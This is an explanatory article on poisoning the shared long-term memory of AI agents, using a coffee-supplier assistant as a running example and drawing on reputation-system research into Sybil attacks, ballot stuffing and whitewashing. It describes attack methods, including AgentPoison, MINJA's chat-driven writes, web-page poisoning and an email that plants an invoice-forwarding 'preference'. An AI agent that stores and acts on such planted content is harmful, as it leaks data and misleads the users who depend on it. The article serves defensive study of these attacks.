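# Poisoning the long-term memory of multi-user AI agents, and what attacks on reputation systems teach about it

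## How agents remember and how reputation systems score

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools so that it can take actions, such as sending an email or changing an order, as well as answer questions. By itself, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Many agents therefore have a long-term memory, which is text or records saved after a session ends and later added to the agent's context, the text the model reads before it responds. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store content that serves an attacker in later sessions.

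Some agents serve many people from one shared memory. A person affected by what is stored there may be a stranger to the person who supplied it, and neither may have any way to judge the other. Rating websites have had this problem for much longer. Sellers arrange false praise, rivals post false complaints, and buyers who know none of them act on the resulting score. Researchers have studied those attacks for about 25 years, while most of the work on poisoned agent memory dates from 2024 or later. The older research is therefore a good place to look for defences that might work and for ones that have already failed.

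### The memory cycle

A company that sells coffee machines to cafés might run a single assistant for both customers and staff. Customers reach it through a chat window on the company's website, and the sales team uses it to look up accounts, draft quotes and book deliveries. A café owner mentions in the chat that her street closes to vans at nine, so deliveries have to come earlier. Three weeks after that session ends, a salesperson who has never dealt with her asks the assistant to schedule delivery of a new grinder to the café, and it proposes half past seven, before the street closes.

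AWS's *How it works*, the manual for a memory service that Amazon's cloud division offers to agent developers, describes the steps between those conversations, using a customer-support agent much like this one. During the conversation, the service saves each message as a timestamped event, labeled with the session and the "actor" involved, which may be a person, another agent or a piece of software. A background process then turns the raw conversation into long-term records. In the first step, extraction, a language model follows written instructions to pick out what is worth keeping, for instance as one-sentence facts. In the next, consolidation, a model compares each new fact with the stored records and adds it, merges it into an existing record or drops it.

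When the salesperson's request arrives, the agent runs a semantic search, which looks for records close in meaning to the request. Software usually does this by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then adds the few stored texts nearest to the request to the context. Closeness in meaning doesn't depend on truth, so a false statement about the café's delivery hours would be retrieved as readily as the true one.

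Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for testing agents against memory poisoning, reduce the cycle to two equations. Write $M_t$ for the contents of memory after session $t$, $x_t$ for the user's request and $\tau_t$ for the full record of the session. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

The retrieval function $\rho$ picks the remembered text $c_t$ from the store that the previous session left. The update function $U$ builds the new store $M_t$ from the old one and from what happened in the session, $\tau_t$, including any web page, email or document the agent opened. An attacker who can place text in $\tau_t$ has a chance of placing it in $M_t$.

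Products differ in how much of $\tau_t$ reaches the step that writes memory. The standard AWS process for extracting facts reads only user and assistant messages, so text from a web page reaches that process only if the user or assistant repeats it. The memory systems that Yang and colleagues test also receive the agent's tool calls and their results.

If an agent retrieves a poisoned entry and acts on it, the record of that action may become a new entry. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from persistence, in which the original entry stays in the store and keeps being retrieved. Some systems also rework their memories between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process in which the company's hosted agents review past sessions and memory stores, extract patterns and tidy up the memories. In *A Survey on Long-Term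 Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out a risk of reworking memories in this general way, which is that a general lesson distilled from a poisoned entry may rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative than the entry did.

### What agents keep, and for whom

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about users or the world, such as the hour at which the café's street closes. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes. For example, when a customer complained about a leaking boiler, the assistant asked for a photograph before offering a refund, and the customer was satisfied. Procedural memory holds steps to follow, such as how to issue a quote, from checking the price list to sending the draft to a manager. Dash and colleagues rate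 procedures as the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does, while facts only inform its reasoning. A false step in the quoting procedure can end up in every quote, whereas a false delivery hour spoils deliveries to only one café.

Memory also varies in scope. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory by how far the contributors can trust one another. Private memory belongs to one agent, organisational memory is kept by a team of agents inside a single trusted domain, and community memory pools reports from agents that share no common authority.

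The coffee company's assistant does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its memory is organisational because the company owns the store, but customers write to it, and the company knows no more about a new customer than an auction site knows about a new account. The memory is shared in the sense that matters for poisoning, because the agent can write an entry during one user's session and retrieve it in another's.

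Commercial products support both separate and shared memory. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, AWS's built-in processes for facts and preferences store each record under a path containing the actor's identifier, which keeps each customer's records separate. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share with different access rights, including a store for a whole organisation. Product pages like these are good evidence of how the parts fit together, but not of how well they withstand attack.

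### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email in which the attacker falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left its context.

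According to Dash and colleagues, a prompt injection must be in the context every time it is to work, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. Poisoning is also harder to detect, because the suspicious email and the harmful action may be weeks apart, and a filter that inspects one session at a time may never see them together. By then, the text has also lost its origin. It arrived as a message from a stranger but returns as part of the agent's own notes, which current systems, according to Dash and colleagues, treat as trusted knowledge. If the coffee company's sales team shares one store, the false preference about invoices can come back in any team member's session.

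An attacker can poison an agent's memory with a plausible falsehood, such as a note that a supplier has discontinued its best-selling grinder. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss this note because it contains no commands. In this respect, a poisoned memory is more like a fake review than a computer virus.

### Three kinds of attacker

Lin and colleagues group published attacks by the access that each one assumes, and the differences are large.

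Some attackers can edit the store. At the coffee company, this might be a contractor with a database password. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) assumes this kind of access. The attacker plants entries that make up less than 0.1 per cent of the store and optimises them to exploit how the search compares embeddings. Experiments that assume this access start with the planted entries already in the store, so they can test only whether the agent retrieves them and how it then behaves.

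MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only the chat access that any ordinary user of a shared agent has. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent, step by step, to write the harmful record itself, and the agent stores it like any other record. Such an attack is useful only where users share a memory store, because poisoning a private memory would affect only the attacker.

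An outsider never talks to the agent and controls only something the agent reads. For the coffee company, this could be a supplier's brochure that a salesperson asks the assistant to summarise. Zou and colleagues built eTAMP (2026) on this assumption, using web pages that an agent visits during its normal work. Dash and colleagues specify that the outsider cannot see or change the memory, alter the developer's standing instructions or pose as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. The outsider can only choose the words in the document. Those words can reach memory by several routes, from an explicit command to store something to an automatic summary.

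Dash and colleagues also exclude memory stores shared by several users, arguing that sharing calls for a stronger threat model. Their experiments can therefore show whether an outsider's text gets into memory and steers the agent, but not how many other people the same entry would reach.

### Scores built from strangers' reports

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) defines a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour. Its main example is the auction site eBay, where buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. eBay displayed the running total beside each person's screen name, while Amazon displayed an average. A buyer might never deal with the same seller again, but later buyers would see the rating, which gave the seller a reason to behave well.

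Recommender systems use similar data. They take the ratings or purchases of many users and predict what one user will like, so their output differs from person to person, while a reputation score is normally the same for everybody.

Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, distinguish trustworthiness, a quality someone actually has, from reputation, the collective perception of that quality. Attackers try to make reputation differ from trustworthiness, and how easily they succeed depends partly on the formula used to calculate the score.

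Chard and colleagues have built a reputation system, Cairn, on which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. For each rated entity Cairn keeps two counts, $\alpha$ for favourable evidence and $\beta$ for unfavourable, and both start at 1. A rating $s$ of full weight adds $s$ to $\alpha$ and $1-s$ to $\beta$, which gives an average of $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Since an average over one or two ratings means little, Cairn pulls it towards a neutral 0.5, and pulls less as evidence accumulates:

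$$\text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+3},$$

where $n$ is the amount of evidence so far. Old ratings fade with a half-life of three days. A single rating of 0 against a newcomer makes $\mu = 1/3$ and $c = 1/4$, and the score slips from 0.5 to 0.458. By the same formula, ten such ratings in quick succession bring it down to about 0.18. One liar hardly matters under this rule, but one liar with ten accounts does.

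In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to multiply its reports. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, observes that identities are essentially free on an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key.

Attackers can use their accounts for ballot stuffing, which is false praise for an ally, or for bad-mouthing, which is false complaints about a rival. Requiring proof of purchase is a weak defense against ballot stuffing. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that colluding accounts can deal with one another to generate real transactions to praise. Defending against bad-mouthing involves a trade-off, because the more sharply a score reacts to complaints, the sooner it punishes cheats but the more it exposes honest sellers to slander.

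Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Resnick and colleagues concluded that where people can change names freely, others should always distrust newcomers, including honest ones, until they have paid an entry fee or accepted worse prices.

Other attackers build a good record and then exploit it. Hoffman and colleagues use "traitors" for participants who behave well just long enough to earn trust. Prost calls the pattern oscillation, since the attacker may repeat it. Attackers can also work in teams. One team behaves honestly and supports the reputations of the other, which cheats until its scores are too low to be useful. Then the teams swap roles.

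Most of this also applies to the coffee company. A customer with ten accounts can tell the assistant the same falsehood ten times. A competitor can submit invented complaints about a rival's machines, and a user can contribute accurate notes for months before adding a false one. Dash and colleagues describe an attack that closely resembles ballot stuffing. The attacker repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, across the material the agent reads, and the process that condenses this material into memory treats the repetition as a sign of importance.

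The parts of the two systems pair up as follows.

| Reputation system | Agent memory | At the coffee company |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Memory writer | The café owner in the chat window |
| Rating | Memory entry | "Deliver before nine" |
| Aggregation of ratings | Retrieval of entries | The search for records about the café |
| Displayed score | Context | What the assistant reads before it books the van |

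Aggregation and retrieval make the loosest pair, since an average blends many reports while a search hands over a few of them whole.

### Counting a successful attack

An attack on memory can fail at three points, and each has its own measure. Write success is the share of attempts that put the attacker's content into memory. Retrieval success is the share of later sessions in which that content is retrieved into the context. Behavioural success is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

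An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on copies of the coffee company's assistant, and ten sessions with other users follow each attempt. Fifty attempts leave something in memory. The content comes back in 200 of the 1,000 later sessions, and the agent acts on it in 100. Write success is then 50 per cent, retrieval success 20 per cent and behavioural success 10 per cent. Behavioural success would be 20 per cent if a researcher counted only the sessions after a successful write, and 50 per cent if they counted only the sessions in which the content came back. Lin and colleagues list similarly different rates for InjecMEM, an attack by Tian and colleagues. On the same memory system, its success rate is 76.6 per cent where retrieval has already happened and 35.6 per cent for the stages jointly. They warn that the rates in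 their survey are not directly comparable across works.

Abbreviations add to the confusion. Dash and colleagues test attacks with their own benchmark, MPBench, in which "ASR" and "RSR" have different meanings than in MemoryDojo. *MemSecBench* (2026), another benchmark for memory poisoning, uses a third set of terms.

| What happens | Dash and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *MemSecBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
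| Content enters memory | ASR, out of all attempts | ISR, out of all runs | MPSR, out of all cases |
| Content comes back in a later session | – | RSR, out of all later sessions | – |
| Agent acts on it in a later session | RSR, out of successful writes | BRT, out of all later sessions; BR, share of runs with at least one such session | MESR, out of successfully poisoned cases; E2E-ASR, out of all cases |
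| Agent acts on it in the session where it arrives | – | ASR | – |

The criterion for a successful write also varies. Yang and colleagues count a write as successful when a language-model judge finds even a fragment of the attacker's meaning in the store. Dash and colleagues require the target instruction itself or an equivalent paraphrase. They report an average RSR of 41.05 per cent over two agents, which by their definition means that about two in five of the attacks that had already got into memory went on to change what the agent did. By the MemoryDojo definition, the same figure would mean that the poison turned up in about two out of five later sessions.

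## What theory and simulation show about trusting strangers' reports

The simplest way to stop a liar from using ten accounts is to allow each person only one, but that is very hard to enforce on an open network. Much of the theory of reputation systems is therefore about what can still work when people have as many accounts as they like. The proofs are short enough to follow in outline, and their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions because only some of them hold for an agent's memory.

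### One party, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that one party can nearly always pass as several when no central authority verifies identities. The model favors the defender because every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. Participants know one another only through messages. An honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as the others will accept.

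Under these rules, two identities can prove directly that they belong to two parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A system might therefore set each newcomer a puzzle that uses up computing time. In Douceur's version, the newcomer must find numbers that, when joined to a random number from the challenger and run through a scrambling function, give a result ending in a long row of zeros. The newcomer can find them only by trial and error, but the challenger can check them in one step.

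Such puzzles limit identities by computing power. An attacker with $\rho$ times the power of the weakest participant can present $\rho$ identities, because $\rho$ of the weakest participants could present that many between them with the same total power. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old phone, a rack of servers can solve enough of them to pose as many phones. Unless all newcomers solve their puzzles at the same time, an attacker can also solve them one after another on the same machine and gain an unlimited number of identities.

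Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. If a newcomer needs $q$ members to vouch for it, then $q$ dishonest members can admit any number of fakes. A single attacker with the power of $q+1$ weak participants can do the same by first solving enough puzzles to create $q$ identities, which then vouch for the rest. Even an attacker no stronger than the weakest member can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. It divides the honest members into groups of $q$ and shows each group a different identity, so that $q$ honest members vouch for each one. With 1,000 honest members and $q=3$, the attacker gets 333 identities.

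Douceur concluded that preventing one party from holding many identities would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to test all identities at the same time. It would also require each newcomer to be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest parties. No large network meets those conditions, which severely weakens any rule that relies on an honest majority. If a system can tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest, and each dishonest party can hold ten identities, it can tolerate only about one dishonest party in thirty.

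The coffee company, however, can act as the central authority, for example by accepting notes only from accounts with a paid invoice. Douceur warned that systems often depend on such an authority without acknowledging it. One storage network identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocates the addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the internet's addressing rules would have removed much of that protection. A chat window that asks only for an email address relies on email providers to limit how many addresses a person can have, which they barely do.

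### Why newcomers pay for other people's fakes

When identities are free, a cheat can also discard one that has a bad reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much everyone else loses as a result.

In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and as many newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the full history of every identifier, but a player can take a new identifier at any time and then looks the same as a newcomer.

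With permanent identifiers, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. If each player slips with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the average payoff is at least $1-2\varepsilon$ per round. Free identifiers break this arrangement, because a cheat can take the payoff of 2 and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. The players could deter cheats by threatening to stop cooperating for good after the first defection, but then one mistyped key or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole population.

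The rule that survives is "paying your dues". Veterans defect against newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. A player with a good record then has something to lose, since a new identifier means paying the dues again. For a large population with rare slips, the average payoff is

$$V = 1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

If a tenth of the players are new in each round, $V$ is about 0.947, so distrust of newcomers wastes about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield. If a fifth are new, it wastes 11 per cent.

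Friedman and Resnick proved that, for $\alpha$ below 0.3, no stable set of strategies does appreciably better. The proof rests on two ideas. First, veterans must expect to earn so much more than newcomers that they would gain nothing by cheating and coming back as newcomers. Second, the least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because the veteran then gains part of what the newcomer loses.

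An entry fee would create the same gap without the bad treatment, but people differ in how much a fee hurts them. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich players who feel a fee one-hundredth as strongly as poor ones do, in a game that lasts ten rounds on average. Cheating once earns an extra 1, so the fee must be around 100 to deter a rich player. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from the whole game, so they will stay out.

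They preferred to give each person a single identifier per community, not linked to their real name. An intermediary checks that nobody gets two, and a cryptographic method lets it sign an identifier without seeing it. This restores full cooperation, but it requires a central authority, which Douceur's model leaves out.

In a shared memory, dues would mean giving little weight to what new accounts write. The café owner whose street closes at nine might mention it in her first week as a customer, and the assistant would disregard a true and useful note. Friedman and Resnick also deliberately set aside the problem of false reports, so the players' histories in their model are always accurate, whereas a poisoned memory is itself a false record. Their theorem can therefore guide how to treat accounts that write to memory, but not how to tell a true entry from a false one.

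### Scores that fake accounts cannot raise

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied whether a better formula could ignore fake accounts, even if people can always create them. In this line of work, each account is a point in a network, an arrow from one account to another records how much the first trusts the second, and a reputation function turns the whole network into scores. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the arrows, not on the accounts' names. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links they receive, is symmetric, and so is a plain average of everyone's ratings.

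Their theorem is that no symmetric function can stop an attacker from using fake accounts to rise in the ranking, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score. An attacker can create one fake for every account in the network, including the top-ranked one, and copy all the arrows between them. The network then has two identical halves. Swapping them leaves the pattern unchanged, so the top account and its double must have the same score, and the attacker owns the double. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theory, gives a stronger version, in which symmetric functions fail even when the attacker can add only one account.

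Asymmetric functions start from an account that someone trusts for reasons outside the network, and spread trust from there along the arrows. A copy of the network gets no trust if no arrow leads to it from the real network. One such function, max-flow, treats arrows as pipes and scores an account by how much water could reach it from the starting account. Any water that reaches the attacker's fake accounts must first pass through the pipes from honest accounts to the attacker, so no fake account can score higher than the amount those pipes can carry.

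An attacker can still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose the starting account trusts the attacker with 3 units and a rival with 2, and the attacker trusts the rival with 2. The rival scores 4 and the attacker 3. If the attacker withdraws its trust, the rival drops to 2 and the attacker moves ahead with its score still at 3. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as safe for scores but not for ranks, and PathRank, which looks for the best single path from the starting account, as safe for both. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as safe for ranks too, which can hold only if the attacker doesn't change its trust in others.

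Stannat and colleagues also identify a weakness more relevant to memory. Cheng and Friedman consider the highest score any one fake can reach, whereas Stannat and colleagues add up the scores of all the fakes. Max-flow calculates each score separately, so an attacker with 3 units of trust can pass 3 units to each of a hundred fakes, giving each a score of 3. None of the fakes outranks the attacker, but if scores determine who gets help or which entries reach an agent's context, a hundred accounts with middling scores can get far more help or context space than one account can.

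A memory system that accepts whatever the largest number of customers report is symmetric, and no change to how it counts reports will make it safe while accounts are free. An asymmetric system would start from the person asking. For the salesperson, the assistant could give most weight to her own notes, then to those of colleagues she works with, and so on outwards. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation of this kind necessary for a Sybil-proof reputation system. But personalisation also shuts out honest strangers. Nobody in the sales team has dealt with the café owner, so the assistant would give her note no weight for any of them until someone they trust vouched for her.

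### Limiting what each account can do

Recommender systems have an advantage over the networks described so far because the person who receives a recommendation often rates the item afterwards, which shows whose advice was good. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami used this feedback in an algorithm called the influence limiter, which can be added to an existing recommender system.

Raters express their opinion of an item one after another, and each opinion would normally move the system's prediction from some value $p$ to a new value $q$. The limiter lets it move only a fraction $\beta$ of the way, where $\beta$ is the rater's current reputation $R$, capped at 1. Once the user's own verdict comes in, the rater's reputation changes by

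$$\Delta R = \beta\,\big(L(p)-L(q)\big),$$

where $L$ is the squared error of a prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters who improve predictions gain reputation and those who spoil them lose it.

A rater can lose at most $\beta$ on any item, and $\beta$ never exceeds the rater's reputation $R$, so reputation cannot fall below zero. Because squared error is a bowl-shaped curve, moving a prediction a fraction $\beta$ of the way in a bad direction adds no more error than the rater loses in reputation. An account can therefore add no more error over its lifetime than the reputation it started with, and an attacker with $n$ accounts can add at most $n$ times as much.

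The system has to start every account at a reputation of 0.001 to limit 1,000 fake accounts to one unit of damage in total, the equivalent of a single completely wrong prediction. Honest newcomers start there too. Reputation can at most double with each item, so even a perfect rater needs ten items to reach full influence, and until then the system partly ignores good advice. In a 2008 follow-up paper, *The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems*, Resnick and Sami proved that any system that limits $n$ fake accounts to $c$ units of damage must discard useful information from each genuine rater, in an amount that grows at least in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. The logarithm keeps this loss tolerable, since preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand raises the ten items only to twenty.

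*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol with a related guarantee for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user. A user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings and does not depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Because the limit is per malicious user, an attacker who can pose as many new users can still multiply the damage.

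Prost found the same trade-off in simulations on synthetic data. Its design bases an account's reputation on the lowest of several signals instead of their average, so inflating one signal achieves little. Networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale, but the design also weakened the link between rank and quality among honest accounts.

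### Cairn's arithmetic

Cairn, the shared rating memory for AI agents that Chard and colleagues built, has limits on individual reports but no theorem about attackers. Its two counts, $\alpha$ for favourable and $\beta$ for unfavourable evidence, define a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a success rate. The starting values of 1 and 1 treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before each update, the evidence beyond those starting values fades with the time $t$ in days since the last one:

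$$\alpha \leftarrow 1+(\alpha-1)\,2^{-t/3}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 1+(\beta-1)\,2^{-t/3}.$$

Cairn then adds the new rating, with a weight of 1 if the rater has used the tool and 0.5 if the rater has only inspected it.

When an unrated tool receives $m$ false zeros in quick succession, Cairn's confidence in the evidence is $m/(m+3)$ and the score works out as

$$\text{score}=\frac{m}{m+3}\cdot\frac{1}{m+2}+\frac{3}{m+3}\cdot\frac12 .$$

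One zero gives a score of 0.458, as before, three give 0.35, and nine give 0.193. The formula ignores who sent a report, so it limits the effect of each report but not the total effect of an attacker who sends many. An attacker can raise a score just as easily. Cairn recommends only tools with a confidence of at least 0.3, and two fake perfect ratings lift an unknown tool to a score of 0.60 with a confidence of 0.4.

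Letting old ratings fade both hinders and helps an attacker. The attacker has to keep posting to hold down the score of an otherwise unrated tool, though one false zero a day is enough to keep it near 0.28. But honest high ratings fade at the same speed, so good tools that agents seldom use are the easiest to slander. Twenty fresh perfect ratings give a score of 0.895, but after six days without new ratings they count as only five, and five false zeros cancel them exactly.

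### Cairn in simulation

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule on a simulated population in which agents repeatedly choose a partner, receive a right or wrong answer and submit a rating. They averaged the results over 100 runs with different random seeds and replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with 5, which makes scores move more slowly. The agents followed six fixed behaviours.

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
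|---|---|---|
| Honest | always right | truthful |
| Faulty | right with a fixed probability | truthful |
| Persistent liar | always wrong | truthful |
| Slanderer | always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | right only for its own clique | 1 inside the clique, 0 outside |
| Camouflage | right at first, then wrong | truthful |

Four of the six rate truthfully, including the persistent liar, which lies in its answers but not in its ratings. Their results therefore show how well Cairn turns honest ratings into a score, and it does this very well. The scores of faulty agents ended up within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. The system caught 95 per cent of camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest when the researchers ran the simulation for longer. But few agents called an agent once it had been caught, so the evidence against it faded, it gradually came back into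 use, and the system had to catch it again.

Memory poisoning consists of false testimony, so the results for slanderers and colluders are more relevant to it. The system almost never condemned an honest agent while slanderers were a minority, but it condemned nearly all of them once slanderers were about as numerous as honest agents. Colluding cliques likewise went undetected once they were no longer a minority. The change is sudden because all honest agents receive roughly the same mix of true and false ratings, so their averages fall below the threshold at about the same point. A majority here means a majority of the ratings, which, by Douceur's argument, an attacker on an open network can get by creating enough accounts.

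How agents chose partners mattered as much as the number of liars. Chard and colleagues measured detection by F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the bad agents and rarely accuses good ones. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 with a hard filter that allowed only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. Under this filter, suspected liars got no more calls, so the other agents did not collect the evidence needed to identify them.

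A liar that no one calls can't mislead anyone, so a low F1 does not mean that the filter let liars do harm. The danger is greater for honest agents. With the simulation's settings, one false rating of zero gives a previously unrated agent a score of 0.472. The filter would then exclude the agent, preventing it from earning the ratings that could clear it.

These simulated attackers are also simpler than real ones. None of them adjusts its behavior in response to its own score, and none combines tactics, for instance by giving good answers until it is trusted and then slandering its rivals. An attacker that did so might succeed well below parity.

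### Ranking agents by use and competence

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a different ranking, AgentRank-UC, for a marketplace in which AI agents hire one another. It extends PageRank to two networks, one recording how often agents choose each other and the other how well the work turned out. After each period, usually an hour or a day, every agent reports totals for the agents it hired, including calls, successes, quality, cost and delay. The ranking gives more weight to recent reports.

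Their simulation includes several types of agent, sudden changes in performance and adversarial behaviour. AgentRank-UC outperformed rankings based on use alone or competence alone, and Krishanamachari and Rajesh report that it resists Sybil-style manipulation. Cheng and Friedman's theorem suggests that any lasting resistance comes from outside the formula. Plain PageRank is symmetric and so open to fakes, and a ranking derived from it needs some fact from outside the network to tell accounts apart. The surrounding protocol supplies several such facts. It gives more weight to accounts that the marketplace has verified, that have put down a deposit or that run on hardware able to prove what software it is running. New identities start with little influence and gain it over several periods, which is a form of dues for newcomers.

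The protocol also lets an agent confirm how many calls it received, but this does little against a ring of fake accounts that hire one another to inflate their figures, because members will confirm each other's inventions. Random audits are more promising. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest checking 1 to 5 per cent of the reported relationships in each period. With daily reports, a single false relationship would have an even chance of escaping selection for about two weeks at 5 per cent and ten weeks at 1 per cent. But ten accounts that all report on one another create 90 relationships, and even a 1 per cent audit would select at least one of them on about six days in ten. The auditor would then still need evidence that the ring cannot fabricate.

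### From an average to three retrieved entries

If 1,000 people gave a coffee grinder five stars and an attacker added three one-star ratings, the average would slip from 5 to 4.988, and nobody would notice. The attacker would need 334 one-star ratings to bring it below 4.

Now suppose that the assistant's shared memory holds 1,000 customers' notes about the grinder and the attacker adds three more. When a salesperson asks about the grinder, the assistant retrieves the three entries closest in meaning to her question. If all three are the attacker's, the assistant has only planted notes about the grinder to draw on when it answers, even though they make up 0.3 per cent of the store. The honest majority that protected Cairn's scores does not help here, because the search selects notes by their similarity to the question, regardless of how many customers agree with them.

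Three perfectly placed entries are the worst case, and experiments are needed to show how often attackers achieve it. Consolidation might merge three near-identical notes into one, which would leave two places for honest entries. But few subjects in a company's memory have 1,000 entries. There may be only one entry about deliveries to a particular café, and one or two false notes would match or outnumber it.

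Retrieving fifty entries and having the model go with the majority might restore some of the protection that averaging gives on a question like delivery hours, if the entries come from fifty different people. It does not help much with procedures, because two sets of steps for issuing a quote have no average, and an agent usually follows one of them. A false rating in Cairn can be no lower than 0, but there is no similar limit on the harm from an entry that tells the agent to copy invoices to an outside address.

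Cairn publishes scores and also searches the written reasons that accompany its ratings, much as an agent searches its memory. An agent describes a task, and Cairn returns the tools whose reviews match the description best. Chard and colleagues tested this search on 894 task descriptions from Cairn's live records, without any attackers. The tool the agent had actually used appeared among the first five results in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was 34 per cent for tools with mostly bad reviews and 72 per cent for the others, because reports of failure resemble the description of a task less than reports of success do. The same could happen at the coffee company. A colleague's note that "the early slot for the café turned out to be a hoax" may match a request to schedule a delivery less closely than the hoax itself does, in which case the assistant would retrieve the hoax without the correction.

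Feedback is also much scarcer in agent memory than in the systems these theories describe. The influence limiter relies on the user's own verdict, Cairn needs a rating after each use, and Friedman and Resnick assume a complete and accurate history. Often nobody rates a memory entry. The salesperson sees a proposed delivery time and may never learn which note it came from. The driver will complain if the van gets stuck, but if a false note says that the supplier has discontinued the grinder, the assistant stops offering it and customers don't know to complain. As with Cairn's hard filter, acting on the false information prevents anyone from gathering the evidence against it. Developers who want trust scores for memory writers will need some substitute for the missing verdicts.

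Douceur's theorem carries over to agent memory with the least change because it concerns identities, whether they submit ratings or memory entries. Like the other proofs, it establishes what an attacker could do under stated conditions, not how many attackers will try. Researchers set the number of dishonest accounts in a simulation, so estimates for a live service, where attackers determine that number, have to come from field data, such as the Sybil rates measured in a live agent registry.

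## Field studies of manipulated reviews and agent ratings

A well-made fake review on a live rating site looks the same as an honest one, so researchers cannot count the fakes directly. They need clues from outside the review, such as who would profit from it or who paid for it. Every such clue misses some fakes and may implicate some honest reviewers.

### Hotels with a reason to cheat

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel sites with different rules about who could post a review. TripAdvisor let anyone post, while Expedia required the reviewer to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a credit card record. The study used reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities, collected in October 2011.

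The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that gap could arise because the two sites attract different travellers. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore looked at whether the gap was wider for hotels whose owners or neighbours had more to gain from cheating. A hotel can gain guests when a competitor within walking distance gets bad reviews. An owner with several hotels risks more by cheating than an owner with one, because a fake review helps one hotel but getting caught can hurt them all. For example, when an executive of an Irish hotel was found to have solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

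The study measured how much higher each hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews was on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. This difference was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel whose owner had no others than for isolated hotels, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with the average 120 TripAdvisor reviews. If a company with many hotels owned one of the neighbours, the difference was 2.5 points lower. An independent hotel with a small owner also had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner would have had.

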